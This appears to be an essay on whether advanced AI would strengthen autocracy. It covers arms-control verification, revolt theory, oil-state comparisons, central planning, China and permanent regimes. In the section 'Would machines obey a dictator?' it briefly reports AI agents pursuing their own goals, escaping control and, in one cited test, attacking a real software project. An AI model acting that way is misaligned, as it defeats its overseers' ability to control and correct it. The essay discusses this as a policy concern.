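Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would go much further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

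### Checking what the other side does

Even a signed promise would be difficult to verify. During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos. Satellite images can also reveal large data centres, but not what the chips are computing, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy in hours. Checking that a human is involved in military decisions is even harder. An officer who approves 500 targets a day by pressing a button is technically involved, and either army could remove him from the process with a software update.

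Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Advanced chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots matched the developer's account of the training. For this to work, China would have to let foreigners inspect some of its most sensitive computers, and American companies would have to trust inspectors not to steal their secrets.

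Leaks can partly replace inspections, but they are more likely in a democracy. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Party chief at the time, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The American government has lied about secret programmes too. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence denied to the Senate that the National Security Agency knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. Less than three months later, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor, that showed it did.

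This difference makes a treaty harder to negotiate. American officials would want inspections because they couldn't count on a Chinese leaker like Edward Snowden to expose violations. Chinese officials would have less to gain from agreeing to inspections, because they could learn a lot about American compliance from the newspapers.

The incident channel does not need inspectors, because either government can use it whenever a warning would help both. But Chinese officials can pass on only what frightened subordinates have told them, and American officials can pass on only what companies have noticed and either chosen or been forced to disclose.

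## Whether advanced AI would end the link between freedom and prosperity

All the evidence on freedom and growth comes from economies that ran on human work. A ruler who wanted a rich country needed people to study, invest and invent, and people do these things less willingly when they fear him. In the earlier factory example, an entrepreneur refuses to build because the ruler might seize the factory. If state-owned machines could design, build and run it, the ruler wouldn't need her or have to promise not to seize it. The estimate that democracy eventually makes a country about 20% richer uses data from 1960 to 2010, so it can't show what would happen in an economy where machines did this work.

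### Why rulers gave people the vote

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that a major decline in democracy is more likely than not in the long run. Part of the argument is that two centuries is a short time, and witch-hunting in Europe also spread and vanished within about that long. But Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer, so the length of the trend is weak evidence either way.

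Garfinkel's better argument is about why democracy spread. It uses the theory in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that elites share power because they fear a revolt. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and ordinary people get 30. If they revolt and win, the fighting destroys half the output and they take the remaining 50. If they lose, they get 20. With a 60% chance of winning, they can expect 38 on average (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20), more than the 30 they get now, so revolt is worth the risk.

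The elite could offer them an extra 20 a year but would have no reason to pay once the danger had passed. If a revolt is possible only one year in ten, the offer is worth about 2 a year, and 32 is still less than 38. Elections solve this commitment problem because voters can keep taxing the rich in quiet years. If democracy gives ordinary people 45 every year, they accept it, and the elite keeps 55 instead of risking everything.

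Now suppose machines do the work of the police and the army, and the chance of a successful revolt falls to 10%. Ordinary people would then expect only 23 from revolting, less than the 30 they already have, so the elite doesn't need to concede anything. In this example, the same is true whenever the chance of success is below a third.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that English constituencies close to the farm riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. South Korea's generals gave way to mass protests in 1987. But American occupiers brought democracy to Japan after 1945, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any danger of revolution. Garfinkel accepts that the theory leaves out culture and can't explain many cases.

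### What a strike would cost

Workers can also put pressure on a government by refusing to work. A standard formula makes output depend on capital, K, and labour, L:

output = K^0.4 × L^0.6

In a competitive economy, the exponent on labour equals the share of national income that goes to workers. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), that share has been around 60% in the United States for over a century. With an exponent of 0.6, a strike that halves the amount of labour reduces output by 34% (0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66). If AI lowers the exponent to 0.05, the same strike reduces output by about 3%. Even if 99% of workers stayed at home, output would fall by only 21%, compared with 94% today.

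The formula treats all workers alike, but a few hundred people who run power stations or repair chip factories might still be able to stop the economy. It also leaves out votes, property and weapons, which can give people power whether or not they work. The fall to 0.05 is also an assumption. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which people may always have enough work if automation is slow, but wages collapse if machines can eventually do everything.

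History also gives reason to doubt the argument. Stalin badly needed workers, but he made it a crime for them to leave a job without permission. Slave owners also needed labour, and they got it by force. Being needed gives workers power only if they can refuse to work, or if the job requires skill and goodwill that a ruler can't get by force. The argument therefore applies better to engineers than to miners, and it doesn't show that losing economic importance would take much away from people who have no political power now.

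### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their people's work. Saudi Arabia, for example, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to many countries what oil has done to some. Governments build schools and courts partly because educated, secure people produce more and pay more tax. If the money came from AI companies instead, that reason would disappear. In 2022, taxes on companies made up only about 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue.

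But people fare very differently from one oil state to another. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend oil money on their people when they fear rebellion, and Oman's sultan had faced a serious one. If AI made rebellion hopeless, rulers would lose this reason to spend on their people.

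Norway found oil when it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies didn't. If AI works like oil, the institutions a country has when the money arrives could matter a great deal.

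Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes two decades of research that links oil to autocracy, civil conflict and slow growth. The link to autocracy is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own past and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. As with income and democracy, much of the pattern across countries may come from older differences between them.

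Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, also doubt that AI resembles oil. In the original theory, a rentier state lives on money from abroad and needs only a few citizens to collect it. A government that taxes privately owned AI still depends on the owners, who could shut down production or refuse to pay. This is a good reply if millions of people own the AI, but if five companies own it, the government only has to please those companies.

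Goldstein and Salib answer that voters could then tax those companies heavily, because a democratic leader needs so many supporters. A dictator with $10 billion to spend can give a thousand generals and officials $10 million each. An elected leader with the same budget who needs 20 million votes could give each voter only $500, so schools and hospitals that everyone can use are a cheaper way to win support. This mechanism would work even if nobody had a job, but it requires honest elections, which the pessimists expect to weaken.

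### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might happen even if nobody wants to be a dictator. They argue that governments serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. We rarely notice this dependence because no government has ever been free of it.

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces didn't shoot. Some commanders and men were unwilling to. An army of machines might shoot if ordered to. Machines have begun to replace security personnel in a small way. Yang reports that Chinese localities with facial recognition hired fewer police overall, though a larger share of those they hired were educated desk officers who worked with the software.

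In the milder of Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, people still vote and may be richer than ever. But politicians rely on AI to draft laws that few people understand, and companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A country that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. National income could rise quickly while most of the economy consists of machines serving other machines, so GDP per person would become a poor guide to how people live. In the harsher scenario, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

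Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues underestimate voters, because people without work would still vote, and would vote for a share of the wealth. If taxes gave them half of national income, they would remain the main customers for what machines produced. Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

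Rich democracies have been hard to destroy. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that economic development continues to sustain party competition and that even determined demagogues have rarely ended it. But nearly all those rich democracies also needed educated workers, so we can't tell whether they were protected by their wealth or by that need. AI might increase wealth while removing the need for educated workers.

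### Could AI plan an economy?

Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. People have long hoped that computers would prove him wrong. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes how Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the Soviet economy in 1962, which worried the CIA enough that it set up a special task force.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think advanced AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can record knowledge that used to exist only in a worker's head, and it can process much more information than any manager. They model a company with a headquarters and N local managers. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, it is always better for them to own the local equipment, because they then have more reason to invest effort. If AI lets headquarters obtain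 that knowledge, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Here λ is how many times as valuable a manager's extra effort is when headquarters coordinates everyone. K is the number of branches headquarters can track, and α is the share of the effort's value a manager could produce without headquarters. In a chain of 101 cafés with α at 0.5, coordination has to make effort more than 7.6 times as valuable if headquarters can track only 20 cafés. If AI lets it track all 101, about 1.5 times is enough.

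Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support in American retail. The four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. But most of this happened before modern AI, and cheap imports and motorways also helped large chains.

*The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson 2024) gives the standard Hayekian reply that AI can collect information that already exists, but some knowledge comes into being only when people face a real choice. People may not know what they would give up for a shorter commute until somebody offers them one at a price. A company can plan internally because markets outside it set prices for what it buys and sells, but a planner running the whole economy would have no such prices. DBx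 (2026) writes that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can, and quotes a statement in which even an AI company, Thinking Machines, makes a version of the Hayekian argument.

This reply is convincing against a planner who abolishes markets but, as a reader's comment at Cosmos Institute points out, weaker against one who keeps markets and centralises much more than is possible now. In a 2023 essay carried by Khaleej Times, Acemoglu raised the related worry that even in a market economy, a few AI companies might control much of the information people receive.

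AI could also spread power out. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb notes that a company's headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy, such as how to forecast demand or run a supply chain. If AI gives a café owner that knowledge, she may not need to be part of a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about command economies.

Central planning may matter less to the dispute about autocracy than it seems, because China's rulers already use markets and can benefit from AI without solving Hayek's problem.

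### "Autocracy 3.0"

Yang describes how slow growth could lead back to coercion. Autocracy 1.0 is rule by fear, as under Mao. Autocracy 2.0 is the later system of promises people could partly believe, which depends on growth. When growth slows but expectations stay high, the Party can either give up some control to revive the economy or use more force. Yang thinks recent trends point towards force, and that technology makes it cheaper. An Autocracy 3.0 might then resemble Autocracy 1.0 with much better technology.

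The surveys, purges and sudden regulations described earlier support the first half of this argument. Yang also cites research showing that the Party's influence inside companies has risen substantially since 2017, though much of it may be rhetorical. The second half is a forecast, and he says China could still take a different path.

AI might restore growth, which would give the Party less reason to use force. But if it also replaced workers, the Party would lose one of its best methods of control, which is providing jobs. Yang reports that state-owned firms became more likely to hire Uyghur men after outbreaks of ethnic violence, possibly because a job is both a reward and something to lose. A student who expects machines to do every good job has little reason to study for the college entrance exam or to be grateful for it. The Party would then have to pay people for their loyalty or govern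 without it.

### Would machines obey a dictator?

The pessimistic argument depends on AI doing what the ruler wants. Goldstein and Salib object that AI agents may have goals of their own, so a ruler who replaced his army with them might face new rivals. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to AI that escapes their control. The test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project shows that today's developers can't fully control their systems.

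A sensible dictator might therefore keep human soldiers for longer. But if the machines did escape his control, ordinary people wouldn't automatically gain it. They could end up ruled by machines they can neither vote out nor bribe. If researchers learn to make AI reliably obedient, which is partly the aim of most safety work, the dictator would no longer have this reason to keep human soldiers.

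A better objection is that progress may still depend on open criticism. Even if an AI scientist discovers that a dictator's favourite project is failing, somebody has to be willing to tell him. Political censorship hasn't made Chinese models much worse at mathematics, but computers can check proofs, and the results are rarely politically sensitive. Economics, public health and military planning are harder because the truth in those fields often embarrasses officials. I expect an autocracy with advanced AI to do well in engineering but keep making bad policy.

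Even so, a ruler could allow free criticism inside the laboratory and forbid it outside, much as Soviet physicists had more freedom than Soviet historians. If machines did the criticizing, he could keep it entirely private, and science would no longer give him a reason to tolerate a free press.

### Who owns the machines

Democracies could answer the oil comparison by giving people a share of AI while people still have the power to demand one. A government might build up a fund like Norway's, pay everyone a dividend, or make cheap, capable models widely available. Goldstein and Salib point out that the distribution of ownership depends partly on tax policy, not on technology alone.

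Shares alone wouldn't be enough, because a ruler who controlled the courts and elections could cancel the dividends. Saudi citizens get oil subsidies but can't vote on them. Ownership helps most if it gives people something they can withhold, such as control of the computers in their own town or a vote in the companies that run them. Democracies would also have to decide whether AI systems can ever vote, because if they could, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters.

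### Regimes that might never end

Dictatorships have always changed because dictators die. Deng Xiaoping could reverse Mao's policies only after Mao died. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this source of change. A government could store an exact record of its goals, keep many copies, and use AI to check that officials and later AI systems still followed those goals. The paper argues that such an institution might last for millions of years.

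A small change in yearly risk makes a large difference over such periods. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.001%, the regime has a 99% chance of lasting that long.

Goldstein and Salib reply that permanent rule requires one institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. They add that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights are designed to stop anyone from getting such power. Permanent rule is therefore unlikely while America and China each have advanced AI and nuclear weapons. Their argument is less reassuring if one of them wins decisively, which some supporters of a democratic lead hope for.

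A democracy could also make its mistakes permanent. If Americans had made their laws unchangeable in 1850, they would have kept slavery. A coalition of democracies that used AI to lock in today's values would prevent the kind of correction that makes democracy worth defending. A permanent autocracy is still the greater danger, because a permanent democracy could at least allow its citizens to change their minds.

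### Early signs

The pessimistic argument has several steps, and a person can accept some and reject others. The signs in this table would help show which are right.

| Step | What it rests on now | Sign in favour | Sign against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace most human work | Forecast | Workers' share of income falls far below 60% | Wages keep rising with output as AI improves |
| Rulers concede power when they fear revolt | Historical evidence, with many exceptions | Strikes and protests that once worked stop winning concessions | They still work in highly automated countries |
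| Governments that don't need workers neglect them | Disputed evidence from oil states | Governments living on AI taxes cut schools and health care | They pay dividends and keep funding services |
| AI replaces soldiers and police | Small changes in Chinese police hiring, then forecast | Forces shrink and still defeat large protests | Governments still depend on people who can refuse orders |
| AI makes central control more efficient | A model, and retail data mostly from before modern AI | Firms that centralise decisions with AI outgrow the rest | Small firms use AI to take business from large ones |
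| A regime becomes permanent | Forecast | One government gains military AI that no rival can match | Several countries stay close in AI, and leaders still leave office |

The Gulf monarchies may provide an early test. Most working citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have government jobs, many of them office jobs that AI could soon do, and their rulers already need little tax revenue from them. Drago and Laine's argument will look much stronger if the rulers replace these office workers with AI and stop paying them. If the rulers keep paying them, this would suggest that rulers may still have reasons to look after people whose work they don't need, though one of those reasons could be fear of revolt.
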